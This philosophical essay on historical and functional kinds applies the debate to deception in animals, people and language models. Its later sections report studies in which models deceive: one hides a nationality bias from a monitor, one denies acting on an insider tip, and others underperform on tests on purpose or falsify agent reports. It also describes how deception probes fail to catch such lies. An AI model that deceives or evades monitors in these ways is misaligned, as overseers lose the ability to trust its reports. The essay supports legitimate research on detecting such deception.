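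Manufactured things can form historical kinds too. Every 1969 Plymouth Valiant came from the same plans, materials and machines, so the cars shared the size of their piston rings and the shape of their door handles. They also shared weaknesses that no handbook listed, such as fenders that rusted long before the rest of the body if the car was kept outdoors. A mechanic who had repaired a few Valiants could predict a good deal about the next one. Chairs are a looser case. They are alike because most designers copy earlier chairs and every chair has to fit the human body. Millikan thinks that few historical kinds are rich and regular enough to support a science, but that biological species are.

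### Cats with and without tails

Most mammals like sugar, but domestic cats show no preference for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to a broken gene, *Tas1r2*, which in other mammals codes for half of the sweet receptor. The cat's version lacks a stretch of 247 DNA letters. Six domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had similar damage.

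Other meat-eating lineages have lost the same gene independently, according to *A Matter of Taste*, a review of how vertebrates lose taste receptors. But the ferret and the Canadian otter, also meat-eaters, have kept it intact. Someone who had studied only domestic cats could predict that the tiger's gene is missing the same stretch. If they projected to other meat-eaters because of the shared diet, they would often be right that the gene no longer works, but they would be wrong about the ferret and could not predict which mutation had disabled the gene in the others.

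Projection over cats has exceptions. Many Manx cats have no tail, and Millikan uses them to show how historical kinds differ from eternal ones. If having a tail followed by natural law from the nature of cats, every Manx would have one. In her 1999 paper she attributes such exceptions partly to imperfect copying. In the reply she attributes them instead to variation in a species' genes and environment. The Manx fits both accounts, because the mutation was a copying error when it first arose and cats have copied it faithfully since.

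The genetics also limits projection within the breed. An embryo that inherits two copies of a Manx mutation dies in the womb, so every living short-tailed Manx with such a mutation has one copy. When two of them mate, a quarter of the embryos inherit no copy and grow normal tails, half inherit one, and a quarter inherit two and die. About a third of the kittens born have normal tails, so breeders cannot make short tails universal even among Manx cats. Breeders also deliberately keep some long-tailed Manx. *Genetic epidemiology of blood type, disease and trait variants*, a survey of over 11,000 cats, found one of the three mutations tested in only 9 of 30 Manx.

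Japanese Bobtails have short tails for another reason. *Whole Genome Sequencing Identifies a Missense Mutation in HES7* links the trait in Asian cats to a different gene, and Bobtails breed true. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the Manx that mating two Bobtails would kill some of the embryos. "Short-tailed cat" is thus a mixed class, rather like jade, although all its members belong to a kind that supports thousands of good inductions.

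### Boyd's clusters and Millikan's amendment

John Stuart Mill remarked that a hundred generations had not exhausted the common properties of animals or plants, and that naturalists confidently expected to find more. He did not explain what kept so many properties together. Richard Boyd did, with the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, which borrows the term for how a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he holds that a kind can consist of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member may lack a few of these properties, and there may be borderline cases that no further research would settle. Boyd thinks such cases are unavoidable for species, since a new species arises through populations intermediate between it and the old one.

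Ian Hacking held that people, not nature, decide what belongs in such loosely bounded classes. Boyd replied that how much people decide depends on what a class is for. Geneticists who want to explain anything must define genes to fit the facts, while the definition of a fish fork can be almost entirely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State falls in between, because it involves both consent, which matters to psychology, and an authorized celebrant, which is largely a matter of convention.

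Boyd gave interbreeding, which spreads genes through a population, an important role in keeping species stable. Millikan objects that species that reproduce without sex also stay stable, as do many plants that cross readily with neighbouring species. She thinks the reference to interbreeding matters mainly because it ties a species to one place in history. On her account, species are stabilized over generations in the gene pool, the species' whole stock of genes, and not inside each animal. A new gene persists only if it works with the many combinations of genes already there, and this stops the copies from drifting apart.

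If astronauts found animals exactly like cats on a distant planet, the two accounts would classify them differently. They would be cats if sharing a cluster of properties were enough, but not for Millikan, because they have no historical connection with our cats. In practice, a biologist who found the same 247 letters missing from their DNA would conclude that they were connected with ours after all, since so detailed a match would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. The two accounts differ more over creatures that resemble us only in general ways, like Kim's Martians.

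Millikan accepts that some of Boyd's clusters may have eternal grounds. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, describe Boyd's theory as the emerging standard view but complain that it neglects many kinds scientists use.

### One psychology or four

Millikan's case against a universal psychology begins with the premise that a science needs many generalizations about the members of a single kind, and that something in the world must explain why those generalizations hold of all the members.

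Suppose, as Fodor does, that psychologists define mental states by their causes and effects. Laws that follow from the definitions will hold for Martians too, but we can know them without experiment, just as we can know that pain has the powers that make it up on the subset view. Such laws therefore don't make up an empirical science. Other findings go beyond the definitions. For example, people who hear a list of words tend to recall the first and last ones best, and a definition of memory gives no reason to expect the same of Martians.

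Millikan points out that economists' mathematical models of bargaining also describe how some animal behaviour evolves, but watching stags fight is no evidence about wage negotiations. She concludes that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would be different sciences. She includes robots only on the assumption that their designers did not copy the robots' principles from us, which is doubtful for language models trained on human writing. In the reply she adds that the argument is conditional, because she does not believe that causal roles define mental states.

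She rejects Papineau's appeal to natural selection because it explains only the shared function, an objection much like one Godman later made. She argues that one cannot appeal to a shared niche either, because a species partly creates its niche as it evolves. House flies have not become cleverer by living in our kitchens, and frogs and fish share ponds but swim with different motions.

This argument rules out laws supported only by a shared definition, but not laws for which we can give a further reason. Millikan's own paper contains an example: fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with "astonishingly similar" motions, using different bones and muscles. No definition of swimming requires those motions. The likely reason for the similarity is that water resists any moving body according to the same laws, much as light sets the same limit on every lens. Pigeons and bees may share Shepard's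 curve because they face the same problem of estimation. By Millikan's own account, an eternal kind can rest on any shared property from which others follow, even a relation, provided it is not a relation to one particular thing. "Learner that estimates well from little evidence" could qualify as such a kind. Millikan is therefore too confident when she calls a science of rational beings as such "quite out of the question", although she may be right that the shared laws would be too few to make up a science.

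Millikan's inclusion of apes is also hard to reconcile with the rest of her theory. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived perhaps seven million years ago, and she holds that the interesting groups above the species level are historical kinds. Descent then supports some generalizations about the minds of all the great apes, and fewer about all mammals, which is probably why unpredictable shocks make both rats and people anxious.

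She allows a limited form of multiple realization within our own species. She sees no reason to think that brains vary in how they work more than livers do, and people do not digest food with different enzymes. But people learn different ways of reaching the same end. One person gets to New York by the parkway and another by train, and some get their way by charm and others by tears. Because we inherit much the same basic desires, we can predict that a hungry person will find a way to eat, even if we don't know what way. The firmest laws of human psychology may be rough generalizations of this kind.

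### A tradition and its carriers

Godman wanted a stronger case, in which a kind has varied realizers and still supports many generalizations. Biologists call a feature homologous in two animals if both inherited it from a common ancestor. In *Homology Thinking*, Marc Ereshefsky (2012) argued that we should explain such features by their history. He also argued that this history produces multiple realization, because the processes that build an inherited feature can be replaced while the feature remains. For example, fingers and toes separate in most four-limbed animals when the cells between them die, but in newts and salamanders they separate because they grow faster than the tissue between them.

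Godman doubts that this helps. A newt's toes and a duck's have little else in common, and she thinks an inherited feature usually loses much of its resemblance to related features when the underlying process is replaced. Her example shows that common descent is a weaker guide when the process has changed, but it doesn't prove that the change caused the differences, since the two lineages separated more than 300 million years ago and have diverged in many other ways.

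Culture, she argues, avoids this trade-off. People learn from one another's words and actions, and what they then say or do becomes a model for others. What they pass on can change physical form at every step. Her example is a set of folk illnesses that the anthropologist Linda-Anne Rebhun studied in northeastern Brazil. One is *peito aberto*, or open chest, which strikes a woman whose heart has expanded to take in everyone she feels compassion for, while she suppresses her own anger. To diagnose it, a healer measures a string twice against the patient's forearm and loops it round her chest, where the ends never meet. This knowledge exists as spoken complaints, stories, gestures, the healer's skill and now web pages. An anthropologist can collect it from any of these and use it to predict who will fall ill, what will trigger the illness and where the sufferer will go for help.

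Godman argues that such predictions do not all follow from the definition of the tradition, because some concern things nobody taught. Patients learn to visit a healer, for example, but nobody teaches them that the relief will be temporary, which she offers as a possible finding about the tradition. A tradition can also change its content and remain the same tradition.

Buddhism provides a test of projection across communities. Godman cites Cathy Cantwell, who finds that all Buddhist traditions share a commitment to the Buddha, his teaching and the monastic community, and a rite of "going for refuge" in them. She also finds that more features vary between traditions than are common to all. Suppose a visitor has studied one Japanese temple of the Soto school of Zen, which the monk Dōgen brought from China in the 1220s.

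| Observed in the first Soto temple | Another Soto temple in Japan | A temple of the Rinzai school of Zen in Japan | A Theravada monastery in Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers go for refuge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They chant the Heart Sutra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Priests may marry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meditators sit facing the wall | Yes | No, they face the middle of the hall | No such rule |

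The visitor's projections become less reliable as the communities become more distantly related. Godman expects this and concludes that a broad kind such as Buddhism will support fewer generalizations than a narrow one such as Soto Zen.

A simple calculation shows how quickly copying errors could produce this effect. Suppose each generation lasts 25 years, preserves any given practice with a probability of 98 per cent, and replaces each one it loses with a new one. If two communities separated 200 years, or eight generations, ago, a practice found in the first is also found in the second only if it predates the split and has survived in both. The probability of this is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72 per cent. If they separated 2,000 years ago, it is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or 4 per cent. But if each generation preserves a practice with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the figure after 2,000 years is still 85 per cent.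 Going for refuge probably survived everywhere because followers recite it in a fixed form when they join, so mistakes are easy to notice. Contact between communities would also slow the loss.

The marriage of priests has a different origin. Neither Zen school inherited it from its founders, because Chinese monks were celibate. In 1872 the Japanese government stopped enforcing celibacy on the clergy, and priests of both schools began to marry openly. The schools are alike in this respect because they shared an environment, which is Millikan's other source of likeness. That is why the projection succeeds from Soto to Rinzai but fails for Zen monasteries in China.

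### Books, voices and brains

Kim could object that all these varied carriers share one realizer, the content they carry, just as a program on a disk and the same program in a memory chip are one program. But content is not a physical kind, since ink on a page and vibrations in the air have no physical structure in common. If sameness of content is enough for projection, Kim was wrong to require a single physical kind.

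The objection is stronger if it concerns people. Social scientists mostly want to predict how followers will behave. A meditation manual has no effect until somebody reads it, and a human brain produces the follower's behaviour whether the teaching came from a book or a teacher. Millikan suggests that multiple realization is interesting only where mechanisms work on different principles, not where the same principles operate in different materials. By that standard, paper and voices are different materials for one message, and the mechanism that turns the message into conduct hardly varies. Godman replies that human psychology may limit what people can learn from one another without limiting the physical form in which they pass it on. That is true, but it makes a religion about as mild a case of multiple realization as money.

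Godman's examples are also not functional kinds. A temple belongs to Soto Zen because of where its practices came from, not because of what it does for its members, which a choir or a political party might also do. She therefore gives a reason to project over some kinds with varied realizers, but not over functional kinds such as pain. She accepts this and doubts that there will be a science of pain, eyes or thought in general. In her review of Polger and Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book*, she suggests that philosophers may have found few natural cases of multiple realization because they looked for them among functional kinds and artefacts.

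Hacking raised a different difficulty for any kind made up of people. When experts classify people, those people may change in response, so that the classification no longer fits. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed Boyd's clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to human kinds for this sort of reason. Boyd had argued that classifying people changes them only through ordinary causes, which investigators can study like any others. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, adds that some of the things human scientists classify have a biological basis that keeps them stable. The feedback can also make a group more uniform. A woman whom neighbours and healers treat as having an open chest learns how such a patient behaves, and the next patient learns from her. Godman later extended her account to gender and ethnic minorities in *The Epistemology and Morality of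 Human Kinds*, arguing that pressure to conform to existing models is part of what makes the members alike. But a group's models may change quickly, so a generalization from one decade may fail in the next.

How far such a kind extends is a question for historians. Godman holds that generalizations about a tradition are always local, so what we know of Dadaism, the anti-art movement, applies only to Dadaists and their admirers. But a lineage can be much larger than the community where it is studied. One of the Brazilian illnesses is attributed to the evil eye, the harmful look of an envious person, which people around the Mediterranean also fear. Portuguese settlers probably brought the belief to Brazil, so a researcher who knows the Brazilian version has some reason to expect similar remedies in Portugal. The Brazilian tradition gives no reason to expect the illness called open chest among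 people whose ancestors had no contact with that tradition. If it did turn up there, with the same use of string, one would first look for unrecorded contact.

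## Deception in animals, people and language models

Deception has arisen many times in creatures that never copied it from each other, unlike an illness such as open chest, which people catch only where they have learned it from one another. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer the courtship flashes of *Photinus* males by imitating the flash of a *Photinus* female, then eat the males that fly down to mate. People lie about their age and income. Language models sometimes give false reports of what they have done. The mechanisms behind these cases have very little in common, so deception looks like a functional kind with many realizers.

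Language models are a useful test case because researchers can record their internal activity. Several groups have trained classifiers to recognise deception from this activity, then tried them on new topics, new types of lie and other models. Each trial is an attempt at projection, and the classifier's score measures how well it succeeds.

### What counts as deceiving

Biologists and many AI researchers define deception by its function: a signal is deceptive if it produces a false belief or a response in the receiver that benefits the sender. Biologists often prefer the term "response" because nobody knows whether a male firefly has beliefs. A stricter definition requires the sender to intend that the receiver believe something the sender takes to be false. Research on lie detection often uses a definition between these two. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts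 a false statement as a lie if the speaker believes it to be false, whatever the speaker hopes to achieve.

| Case | Misleads to the sender's benefit | Sender believes the opposite | Sender intends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A *Photuris* female answers a *Photinus* male | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A suspect falsely tells the police she was at home, and they believe her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
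| A salesman sincerely repeats a false claim about his product | Yes | No | No |
| An actor playing a murderer denies the crime | No | Yes | No |
| A model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip, then denies having had one | Arguably | Disputed | Disputed |

Even the functional definition is hard to apply to the last case, which comes from a test AI researchers often use, because it is unclear what benefits a model. The closest parallel to the firefly's meal is probably reward during training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. This is deception by the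 functional definition, but Smith and colleagues think the model more likely learned a simple reflex than a plan to conceal something, because its training was so narrow.

The choice of definition affects which generalizations carry over. Under the functional definition, at least one holds for both fireflies and people, namely that a deceptive signal works only while enough similar signals are honest. If most of the answering flashes came from predators, male fireflies that ignored them would leave more offspring, just as shopkeepers stop accepting a banknote once most examples are forged. This generalization requires only that receivers' responses can change, through learning or natural selection. It does not depend on the sender's nervous system or on the sender having any intention, so it is a good candidate for a D property in Block's sense.

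Other generalizations hold only for deceivers that keep track of their audience. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception in animals that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may be whining because of what it expects its owner to conclude. One way to find out is to watch what it does when its owner is sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining works. Someone who had studied only poker players would wrongly expect an opossum to stop playing dead as soon as its enemy had seen through the trick.

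### Beliefs that change with the prompt

To apply the stricter definitions to a language model, we have to know what it believes. Smith and colleagues explain that we usually work out an agent's beliefs from its desires and actions, because the three fit together and knowing two often lets us infer the third. We can guess an animal's desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and a model that only converses has no actions apart from what it says.

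A language model's statements are also a poor guide to its beliefs, because they change with the instructions it is given. In one test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described its unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

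Researchers classify such cases differently. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same false claim whatever goes on inside the model. Cooney and colleagues don't count the denial as a lie if playing the part has made the model sincerely adopt the false belief.

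The problem also affects models that researchers have trained to lie for study. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have acquired a verbal habit. They therefore trained 13 new models and looked for beliefs that showed up in behaviour. One, asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, used the feminine form *allée* and explained in its written reasoning that the user was female. Asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The better of two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78 per cent of situations unlike those in its training.

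It is sometimes impossible to tell from the words alone whether a statement is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which Meta's model Llama answered a question with exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases other tests had shown that the model knew the answer, and in 112 the denial was honest.

### Training a probe

Researchers usually look inside a language model with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the best-known deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the method.

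1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal."
2. Present it twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.
3. Record the activations at one layer of the network, which for each token are a list of several thousand numbers. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the completed statement is true.
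4. Find a weight for each number such that the weighted sum tends to be high after the dishonest instruction and low after the honest one.

A probe scores a new response by averaging the weighted sum over its tokens. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.0.

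In this training set, every example labelled dishonest is one in which somebody has told the model to be dishonest. The examples therefore fit "this response is deceptive" and "this response follows an instruction to deceive" equally well, just as all the emeralds examined so far in Goodman's example are both green and grue. The only way to find out which description the probe has picked up is to test it on responses that fit one but not the other, such as deception that nobody asked for.

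Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on more elaborate situations, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests, and obtained AUCs above 0.96. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the result for one set of role-played lies, with an AUC of 0.963.

A probe with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm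 in fifteen would be genuine.

### Across topics

Probes transfer best when only the subject of the lie changes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2, a model with about nine billion parameters, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of facts accounted for 2.5 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent.

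Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a related kind of probe that separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained on any one of five types of claim (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements) worked well on the others. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on lies about geography and obtained a perfect AUC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. But all the lies followed the same role-playing instruction and all the honest answers followed a short, plain question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction.

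These results give good reason to expect that a probe trained on lies about whales will also detect similar lies about capital cities in the same model. They don't bear on the dispute between Fodor and Kim, because the same network with the same weights produced both sets of lies. The inference is like projecting from one piece of jadeite to another.

### Across types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then asked whether one probe could detect every type of deception. They took 16 types from a 1991 book on human performance, including the white lie, the bluff, concealment, forgery and the half-truth, and wrote a pair of contrasting instructions for each. They compared three approaches on ten datasets in which Gemma 2 had written the responses. The generic probe, which used Goldowsky-Dill's instructions, had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small separate sample,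 reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797.

| Dataset | Generic probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about general knowledge under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
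| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates what anyone could achieve in practice. If one runs many probes on a dataset and reports the highest score, some of the top probe's lead is luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUC of 0.70 and are tested on 54 responses (the size of the smallest dataset), half of them deceptive. Their measured AUCs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the best of the 16 would score about 0.82 on average, despite being no better than the rest. The real inflation is smaller, since most of the datasets are larger and errors tend to be correlated among probes tested on the same responses. Choosing the best probe this way also requires responses from the new dataset with the lies already correctly marked, whereas projection is supposed to tell us about cases we have not examined.

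Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also had a language model write new test scenarios for each of the 16 types. The probe designed for a type was among the best three on that type in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but not reliably, and in these scenarios the model was again told which sort of deception to practise.

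Many of the probes easily detected several types of deception, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes partly share a signal of deceptive intent. Their finding that instructions matter far more than facts fits a signal of obedience to instructions equally well.

The generic probe's AUC of 0.374 suggests that it responds partly to whether the model obeys its instructions. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson but truthfully admitted that the company had known of software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

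Von Klinski and colleagues tested this idea. They asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared the reply "(13)", which is true but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. On such pairs, a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.170, so it usually scored the false answers as more honest than the true ones. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception performed poorly elsewhere. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had separated true answers from a persona's false ones with an AUC of 0.862 when the two came after different instructions, but only 0.438 when both came after the instruction to play the persona.

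As a remedy, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which obedience and truth conflict. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the persona test. The broader range of examples had ruled out a rival generalization, much as a sample that includes nephrite can rule out generalizations that hold for jadeite but not nephrite.

Ying and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another type of lie. They collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question after the user claimed to hold a doctorate and to believe something else. Probes trained on the five sorts of truth barely detected this flattery, with AUCs of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the types, including flattery, detected them all. So a probe can fail on a new type even if the types have something in common inside the model, because its training examples did not pick out the common part. Ying and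 colleagues also found signals that worked for a single type and others that worked for a few, so lies form a broad kind for some purposes and a narrow one for others, as Block would expect.

The most important difference in practice is between lies that researchers tell models to produce and lies that models tell without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied both in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. The activation directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 expected by chance.

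Luikham measured the probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deceptive responses and the share of honest responses that a probe classifies correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.980 | 0.934 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception score 0.980, against 0.893 for the reverse. Most of the gap arises because spontaneous deception is harder for any probe to detect. Compared with a probe trained and tested on the same setting, the transferred probe scores 0.020 lower on instructed deception and 0.041 lower on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it cannot rely on peculiarities of the instructions.

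A probe trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication from omission correctly identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. In this model, we can therefore project "deceptive" fairly well from instructed to spontaneous cases, but we cannot project the type of deception.

Probes detect deception less well in models trained to deceive than in models given an incentive to do so. Cooney and colleagues found that the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, close to chance, on their 13 trained models. Training was not the only cause, since the probe also did poorly when a prompt made an ordinary model keep the same secret about the user's gender. A second probe, which uses activations recorded while the model answers the question "did you lie?", worked on the prompted version, but its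 median fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained models, probably because of the training.

Al Zami and colleagues show that a probe can easily seem to detect lies when it is detecting something else. In their hardest dataset, nearly all of Llama's lies were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. They built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. When they compared lies only with honest denials in the same words, this detector did no better on Llama than random directions in activation space.

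They then built a second detector from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They added the same denial after every question, so that it was a lie only when the model believed otherwise. The detector separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

### From one model to another

Researchers can transfer either a method for training detectors or a finished detector between models, and most published tests transfer the method. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes on each of 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that the probes tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. This supports the expectation that a new probe will also find some trace of prompted lying in the next model, but it doesn't imply that the trace will look the same.

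Al Zami and colleagues built a lie detector from characters that the models played. It transferred between types of lie better than ordinary probes did in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but it failed in Qwen. Keeping Qwen in character far more often did not help. Someone who had tested only the first three models would have had no obvious reason to expect the method to fail in the fourth.

Nyoma tested whether a probe trained to detect lies in one language model would work in another, using Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which come from different developers and have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The individual numbers in one model's activations do not correspond to those in another's, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations that 48 neutral prompts produced in the same model. With activations described this way, a probe trained on one model detected lies in another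 with a mean AUC of 0.933.

The original lies all came from one role-playing template. When Nyoma trained on role-play in one model and tested on a bluffing game in another, the mean fell to 0.821, still well above chance, which makes it less likely that the probe had merely learned the template. But both formats included an instruction to mislead, all the models were small, and there were only 24 facts. Prompts that called for lies were also longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the probe still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 went from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe still separated the two groups but classified the honest answers as lies. Nyoma could not tell whether prompt length had produced the original result or whether the padding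 disturbed Phi-3 in some other way.

If larger studies confirm the transfer, that would be good evidence that one can learn about lying in one model from another, but it would not show that Fodor was right. A signal that a single probe can detect in several networks is one the networks share, so it is evidence that they realize deception in similar ways, much like the receptors that crayfish share with people. Kim never denied that findings carry over between systems with similar realizers, and these networks have similar designs and training text.

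Fodor's supporters could reply that a pattern of similarities is an abstract property that networks with different weights can share, just as fluids and magnets share a symmetry. This counts against a very strict reading of Kim's demand for a single physical kind. But the reason for projecting would still be a measured internal similarity. Showing that deception projects across unlike realizers would require a regularity that also holds between models with no common signal, and none of these studies tested for one.

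The shared signal may not be part of the mechanism that produces the deception. When Nyoma added the direction that marks lies to an honest model's activations, the model produced incoherent text rather than lies. Ying and colleagues found that steering a model with the direction common to all their types slightly worsened its answers, whereas steering with most of the directions specific to one type improved them. Luikham did turn 97 per cent of a small set of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers by subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication, compared with 35 per cent for random directions. But the directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could detect almost no sign of spontaneous deception. A probe may therefore be detecting a by-product of deception.

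*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a different sort of transfer. Its probes use the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts of what Google's Gemini did as an agent. The probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979, but it detected only 18.9 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Because the activations are GLM's, the result is no evidence about what happens inside Gemini when it deceives. This sort of transfer requires only that deceptions look alike in the transcripts, not that deceivers share any internal feature.

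### From people to models

Researchers use the categories people apply to human deception, and sometimes the expectations that go with them, when they study language models, but nobody has transferred a lie detector from human brains to a language model.

The closest thing to a test comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who used probes for different human types of deception. When the probes scored the same responses, the types fell into a few groups. Probes for white lies, forgery, evasion and exaggeration gave very similar scores, although people judge a white lie and a forgery quite differently. Only the probe for counterfeit evidence gave clearly different scores. If the human types marked different mechanisms in Gemma 2, the probes would probably disagree more. The types do carry some information, since a probe matched to the type of deception did better than the generic one in most of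 the synthetic tests. But a model trained on human writing will have learned what people mean by "white lie" and "forgery", so a good match may reflect its knowledge of the words rather than a resemblance between its deceptions and ours.

Some human signs of lying are clearly realization properties. Smith and colleagues note that interrogation works, as far as it does, because liars tend to be under stress, though people can lie without it. Stress gives people a faster pulse and sweaty palms, and language models have no counterpart to either. Keeping track of the truth while saying something else is a better candidate for a D property, because a liar who loses track will soon contradict herself.

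Two systems may both deceive without sharing any internal sign of it. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal a threat from another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain nothing that represents them, since each one may emerge separately from a search through possible moves. They do not think current language models work quite this way. The example shows only that a regularity in behaviour need not have a regular internal cause.

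Another reason to expect some likeness between people and models is that models learned from human writing, which is full of lies, excuses and cover stories. Copying is one of Millikan's grounds of induction, and it gives us good reason to expect a model's lies to resemble human ones in wording and plot, as Gemini's did when it played the secret service agent. It gives us much less reason to expect the same motives. A person who denies having traded on a tip is usually afraid of punishment. A model may produce the same denial because that is what a trader in a story would say, and if so, we can't infer that it would also destroy the records.

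The test for the whining dog is more informative, because it doesn't depend on what the deceiver is made of. Smith and colleagues recommend an equivalent test for models, which is to change what the prompt implies about the situation and see how the behaviour changes. Suppose a model stops denying the trade when it learns that its manager has already seen the messages, and keeps denying it when the manager hasn't. That would be some reason to expect the model to resemble human liars in other ways, such as keeping its later statements consistent with the lie, but no reason to expect a probe trained on another model to detect the lie.

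## Power-seeking in people and AI systems

People with very different goals often seek power as a means to them. A reformer runs for office, a charity builds up reserves and a company buys out its rivals. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect capable AI systems to do the same, and worry that humans would lose power in the process. This is an argument by analogy from people and institutions to AI systems, although the two pursue goals by very different mechanisms.

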